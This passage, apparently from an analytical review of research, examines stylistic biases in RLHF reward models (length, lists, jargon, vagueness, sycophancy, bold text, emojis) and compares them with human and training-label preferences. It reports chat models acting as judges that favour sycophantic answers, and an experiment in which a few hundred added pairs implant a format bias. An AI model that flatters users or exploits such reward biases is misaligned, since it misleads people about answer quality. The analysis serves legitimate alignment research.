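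The corrected models pick the longer response in about 57% and 54% of pairs, slightly less often than the crowdworkers did. A faithful model could do so in up to 64%, so the correction may have removed some of the raters' real preference for length. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often like more detailed answers and that the right correlation with length may not be zero. But when they used the corrected Qwen model to relabel data for DPO, the resulting answers averaged 174 tokens instead of 254, and their win rate against the starting model was 67.3% instead of 61.7%. GPT-4 judged the answers, so the higher win rate doesn't establish what people would prefer.

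A single length correction for all prompts can also remove length where people want it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites 2025 results by Bu and colleagues on prompts where annotators favour the longer response. On those prompts, balancing the data by length and separating length from quality in the reward model each more than doubled the failure rate.

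## Skywork: style in the training labels and in the reward models

The comparisons on HH-RLHF and OpenAssistant cover only length, and the two responses in each pair also differ in content. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead had people and reward models judge the same responses, rewritten to differ mainly in one feature of style. They tested five features and also looked for them in the reward models' training data, about 80,000 preference pairs that the AI developer Skywork released in 2024.

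The reward models favoured lists about as often as people did. They penalised jargon much less than people did, and they gave higher scores to longer and vaguer responses, which people usually rejected. The training labels can account for the models' preference for lists, but the labels show no matching preference for length.

### Rewriting each response twice

The five features are length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user or validating their opinion) and vagueness (many broad statements instead of a few specific ones). For length, structure and jargon, the team took 100 single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. The 100 questions for vagueness are about research on language processing, and people wrote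 78 of them.

OpenAI's GPT-4o answered each question and then rewrote the answer to contain more of the feature. Comparing this version with the original would be misleading, because a rewrite may also correct a mistake or improve the wording. The team therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the new version again to contain less of the feature, and used the two rewrites as the counterfactual pair.

This removes the effect of rewriting in general, but the two versions can still differ in other ways. For length, GPT-4o's instructions were to change only the response's length, which is hardly possible. In the paper's example on the benefits of exercise, the longer version adds that the exercise could be jogging for 30 minutes a day. In its example of vagueness, the vague version is a bulleted list and the specific one is prose. A reward model biased toward lists might score the vague version higher because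 of its format.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For four of the features, the raters were fluent English speakers in the United States and Britain, recruited through Prolific. The vagueness questions required expertise, so three of the researchers judged those pairs. They knew what the study was testing, which makes their judgments less independent than the others.

### Skew rate and miscalibration rate

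For each counterfactual pair i, let mᵢ be 1 if the model prefers the version with more of the feature and 0 if it prefers the other. Let hᵢ be the same for the human majority. The two measures are

skew rate = (1/N) Σ mᵢ

miscalibration rate = (1/N) Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|

The skew rate is how often the model favours the feature, and the miscalibration rate is how often it disagrees with people about a particular pair. For Bharadwaj and colleagues, the model's skew rate should be close to people's, which need not be 50%, because people may have good reasons to prefer a list.

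Equal skew rates don't imply agreement. Suppose a model and the human majority each pick the more flattering response half the time, but their choices are unrelated. They will then disagree about half the pairs. In general, if the model's skew rate is s and people's is h, unrelated choices give

miscalibration rate = s(1 − h) + h(1 − s)

The lowest possible value is the difference between s and h.

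### People and reward models on the same pairs

The experiment used four reward models, all trained on the Skywork data. They have between 2 and 27 billion parameters and build on Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3. The table shows their average results alongside people's.

| Feature | People's skew rate | Reward models' skew rate | Miscalibration rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | about 89% | 89.5% | 13–15% |
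| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | below 44% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | above 50% |
| Vagueness | roughly 10–20% | about 61% | above 50% |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | slightly lower than people's | 40.6% |

Two entries are inferred from averages. The reward models disagreed with people in an average of 39.4% of cases across the five features. Given the rates for the other four, the rate for length is below 44%. The skew rates differed by an average of 20.5 percentage points, so by the same method the gap for vagueness is 40 to 50 points.

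On structure, the reward models choose lists about as often as people do. The miscalibration rate would be low even if the models and people chose independently, because two unrelated judges who each chose the list 89.5% of the time would disagree in only 19% of pairs. The paper's appendix gives an instruction to remove agreeable language where the one for removing structure should be. This is probably a copying error, but if GPT-4o did receive that instruction, many of the supposedly unstructured versions may have kept their lists.

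The reward models showed no clear preference for or against jargon. They chose the version with jargon slightly less than half the time, while people rejected it in about four pairs out of five. The miscalibration rate would be 49% if the models' choices were unrelated to people's, so the models' choices depended little on which version people preferred in a given pair. The contrast between the versions was also strong, because GPT-4o wrote one for a technically proficient audience and the other for readers without expertise. The questions were ordinary ones from Arena users.

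People chose the longer version in only 30 of the 89 pairs with a clear majority, while reward models chose it more than half the time. The human result is compatible with longer responses winning more often in HH-RLHF and the Arena, because extra length there usually comes with extra content, whereas here GPT-4o had tried to add length alone. With about 90 pairs per feature, the 26-point gaps between people and reward models for length and jargon are too large to be chance.

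The reward models favored sycophancy no more than people did, although they often disagreed about which flattering responses were better. This result may not hold for other reward models or other forms of agreement. In 2026, *One Bias After Another* found sycophancy in five high-quality reward models, along with a preference for the style of particular language models.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested the chat models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. The chat models chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, far more often than people did. Nothing indicates that this difference comes from the Skywork labels, so their results shouldn't be pooled with the reward models'.

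### How much the raters agreed

The miscalibration rate treats the majority vote as correct, but the raters often disagreed with one another. The paper reports an agreement score that counts a unanimous pair as 1 and a two-to-one pair as ⅔. If a share u of the pairs is unanimous,

agreement = u + ⅔(1 − u)

so u is 3 × agreement − 2. This gives 57% for vagueness, 42% for structure, 32% for jargon, 22% for sycophancy and only 16% for length. Three people tossing coins would be unanimous 25% of the time, or a little less if they could also declare a tie, as these raters could.

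People rejected the longer version more often than chance, but their votes on any one pair that differed in length were barely reproducible. A model that always chose the shorter version would disagree with the majority in 33.7% of pairs, and doing much better would require predicting which longer versions the raters happened to like. The reward models' miscalibration on length therefore reflects a good deal of noise in the human votes, and the difference in skew rates is more reliable evidence.

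### Whether the reward models amplified the labels

Bharadwaj and colleagues measured the same features in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork training data. They used a program to count tokens for length, and GPT-4o to identify lists, jargon and vagueness. When only one response in a pair had a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. They conclude that reward models may amplify such imbalances.

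Its main evidence is that, on the counterfactual pairs, the five features have an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. The signs are opposite, so the ratio of the two numbers does not mean that the model relies on these features three times as much as people do. A model that exaggerated people's preferences would have an average correlation below −0.12.

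The averages also combine features that people like with ones they dislike. A strong human preference for lists partly cancels a strong dislike of jargon, so an average near zero doesn't mean people were indifferent to style.

Unlike the 0.11 and 0.72 for WebGPT, both correlations describe choices between two responses, so they are on the same scale. Noise in people's choices can't explain the difference between them, because noise weakens a preference without reversing it.

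The correlations for length are −0.09 for people and 0.67 for the reward model, a much wider gap than for all features together. They are hard to reconcile with the skew rates, which convert (2p − 1) to −0.33 for people and +0.20 for reward models. One reason may be that the 0.67 comes from a single reward model, while the skew rate averages four. The correlations also depend on how much longer one version is. If the longer version always came first in the calculation, they would measure only whether larger additions won more often than smaller ones. With 89 pairs, −0.09 is indistinguishable from zero.

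Each feature gives a different answer when we compare the training labels with the reward models.

**Structure.** The reward models favor structure in 89.5% of the counterfactual pairs, compared with 65.5% in the training labels. People also favor it in close to 89.5% of the counterfactual pairs, so the increase need not mean that the models amplified the preference in the labels. In the training data, a response with a list may lose because it is wrong or incomplete, whereas the two responses in a counterfactual pair have nearly the same content. Suppose a list adds the same appeal in both settings and all other differences between responses follow a normal distribution. The list's advantage is then 0.40 standard deviations of those other differences in the training pairs and 1.25 in the counterfactual pairs. The other differences would have to be about a third as large in the counterfactual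 pairs, which is plausible for two versions of one answer.

**Jargon.** Responses with jargon won slightly more often in the training data, perhaps because they came from models with more knowledge of the subject, but human raters strongly preferred the plain version of the same answer. The reward models' preferences fell between the two. The reward models may have learned that jargon often accompanies good answers without learning that readers dislike jargon itself. That error would come from a limit on what can be learned from the labels, rather than from the reward models exaggerating a pattern in them.

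The correlation between length and the training labels is about the same as on the counterfactual pairs, so it is close to zero or slightly negative. Yet the reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time. This is better evidence of a bias that the labels don't explain, although a single correlation can hide opposite tendencies in different parts of a mixed dataset, as it may in HH-RLHF.

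Some of the Skywork labels also come from machines, although the paper describes the labels as human. One human source is HelpSteer2, whose 7,221 training pairs would make up about 9% of the 80,000. If these were the only human labels and the 2,500 pairs were a representative sample, we could infer almost nothing about people's preferences from the figure of 65.5% for lists. People could have chosen the list every time if the machine-made labels favoured it in 62% of discordant pairs, or never if the machine-made labels favoured it in 72%. Bharadwaj and colleagues don't separate the 2,500 pairs by source, so their analysis can show which preferences the reward models learned from but not whose they were.

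### Retraining on rewritten responses

An experiment in the same paper provides more direct evidence that labels can change these biases. The team selected Skywork pairs in which neither response had a given feature and used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected response. After further training on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, the reward models scored the feature lower. For structure and jargon, the team also included some pairs from Chatbot Arena so that the training data would still contain examples resembling ordinary data.

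When the team combined the new pairs for length, jargon and vagueness, the skew rates moved towards people's.

| Feature | Before | After | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 45.2% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | just over 23% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | 38.5% | roughly 10–20% |

Accuracy on RewardBench fell by only about 0.9%. Retraining for one feature at a time reduced miscalibration by 17 points for jargon and 23 for vagueness. For length, miscalibration fell by 3.4 points, but the 95% interval for the change runs from −17.8 to +11.0, so the drop could easily be chance. We would expect this if the human votes on length were mostly noise.

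The method always trains a reward model to score the feature lower, whether or not people dislike it. The reward models' preference for lists had matched people's, but it fell by 10 points when the team applied the method to structure, and miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The method overcorrected for sycophancy in a similar way, though neither increase in miscalibration was statistically clear.

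### FsfairX: bold text, lists and emojis

*From Lists to Emojis* allows a weaker comparison, for formatting, between another reward model and its training labels. It includes RLHFlow-Preference, a dataset of 700,000 pairs, and FsfairX, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on it. The dataset combines several earlier ones, including HH-RLHF, SHP, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, so people supplied some of its labels and GPT-4 supplied others. Zhang and colleagues list its labeller as a "mixture".

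To test the reward model, the team collected answers to Arena prompts from seven open language models and removed one feature from each answer, leaving the rest unchanged. They made 200 pairs of original and edited answers for each feature and counted ties as half a win. For the labels, the table gives the win rate closest to 50% that is consistent with the shares, as in the Arena table.

| Feature | Chosen | Rejected | Win rate in labels | Win rate with FsfairX |
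|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 2.40% | 1.74% | 58% | 95.5% |
| List | 14.99% | 10.77% | 58% | 68.5% |
| Link | 2.15% | 1.89% | 53% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative opening | 5.58% | 5.19% | 52% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation mark | 15.41% | 15.93% | 49% | 28.5% |
| Emoji | 0.49% | 0.61% | 45% | 15% |

For all six features, FsfairX's win rates fall on the same side of 50% as the labels'. They are much further from 50%, but the difference doesn't measure amplification. When two answers differ only in bold text, even a tiny bonus for it decides every comparison. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a bonus of 0.1 points corresponds to a 52.5% chance of being preferred, but it would produce a win rate of 100% in this test.

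The size of the effects is harder to explain from the labels alone. Bold text and lists have the same minimum win rate in the training data, and lists are about six times as common, but FsfairX favours bold text far more consistently. A pairwise model from RLHFlow, which probably learned from the same data, preferred the answer with emojis 70.5% of the time, compared with 15% for FsfairX. If both models did learn from the same data, the direction of a bias can depend on the type of model or how it was trained.

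Zhang and colleagues also describe the biases of Zephyr, a language model trained with DPO, as consistent with its training labels from GPT-4, but their figures don't support this well. Bold text and lists are more common in the chosen responses, by 20% and 24%, but the reward implied by Zephyr's training was higher for the version with bold text only 37.5% of the time and was neutral on lists. Exclamation marks are slightly less common in the chosen responses, but the version with them got the higher reward 72% of the time.

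A controlled experiment in the same paper gives stronger evidence of a link between labels and bias. The team removed every pair containing bold text or lists from a version of UltraFeedback and trained a reward model on the rest. They then repeated the training with a small number of added pairs in which the responses differed only in format and the formatted one was always chosen.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Win rate for bold text | Win rate for lists |
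|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The largest addition in the table is at most about 500 pairs, so a few hundred consistent examples can create a strong format bias even when a dataset's averages hardly change. However, the added pairs are unusually easy to learn from because the responses differ only in format. The slight preference for bold text without the added pairs may come from the starting model, but with 200 test pairs it is only just larger than chance would explain.

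### Ten reward models and fourteen datasets

*Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) covers more reward models but connects them less closely to their labels. Chosen responses were generally longer than rejected ones in 14 preference datasets, and ten reward models scored more detailed answers higher. Hu and colleagues conclude that human labelling favours longer responses and that reward models learn this "spurious correlation".

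Many of the labels are not human, though. The dataset listed as AnthropicHH uses GPT-4's answers as the chosen responses. Another contains human and ChatGPT answers that its creators collected for comparison, not as preference labels. UltraFeedback appears in two versions, and a reward model labelled a further dataset. People clearly supplied the labels in SHP, WebGPT, HelpSteer and the Arena data. The 14 datasets also overlap, because one of them, the RLHFlow collection, contains several of the others. The results are therefore not 14 separate confirmations of a human preference for length.

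To test the reward models, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 answer the AlpacaEval prompts with no special instruction (the ordinary answers), concisely, and in detail. All ten models gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. FsfairX's averages, for example, were −1.40 for concise answers, 1.83 for ordinary ones and 2.68 for detailed ones. In nine of the ten models, the average rose more from concise to ordinary answers than from ordinary to detailed ones.

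People ranked the three kinds of answers in the same order as the reward models did. In the paper's human evaluation, concise answers beat ordinary ones 10.8% of the time, while detailed answers beat them 61.6% of the time. The reward models' ranking is therefore not evidence of a bias against what people want. The smaller gain from added detail also resembles people's choices.

Hu and colleagues also had people compare the concise and detailed answers with GPT-4 answers of similar length. The win rate rose to 29.6% for concise answers and fell to 56.0% for detailed ones. Making the lengths similar removed about half of each rate's difference from 50%. The rest may reflect what the answers said, or how GPT-4 wrote when it had to keep to a set number of words.
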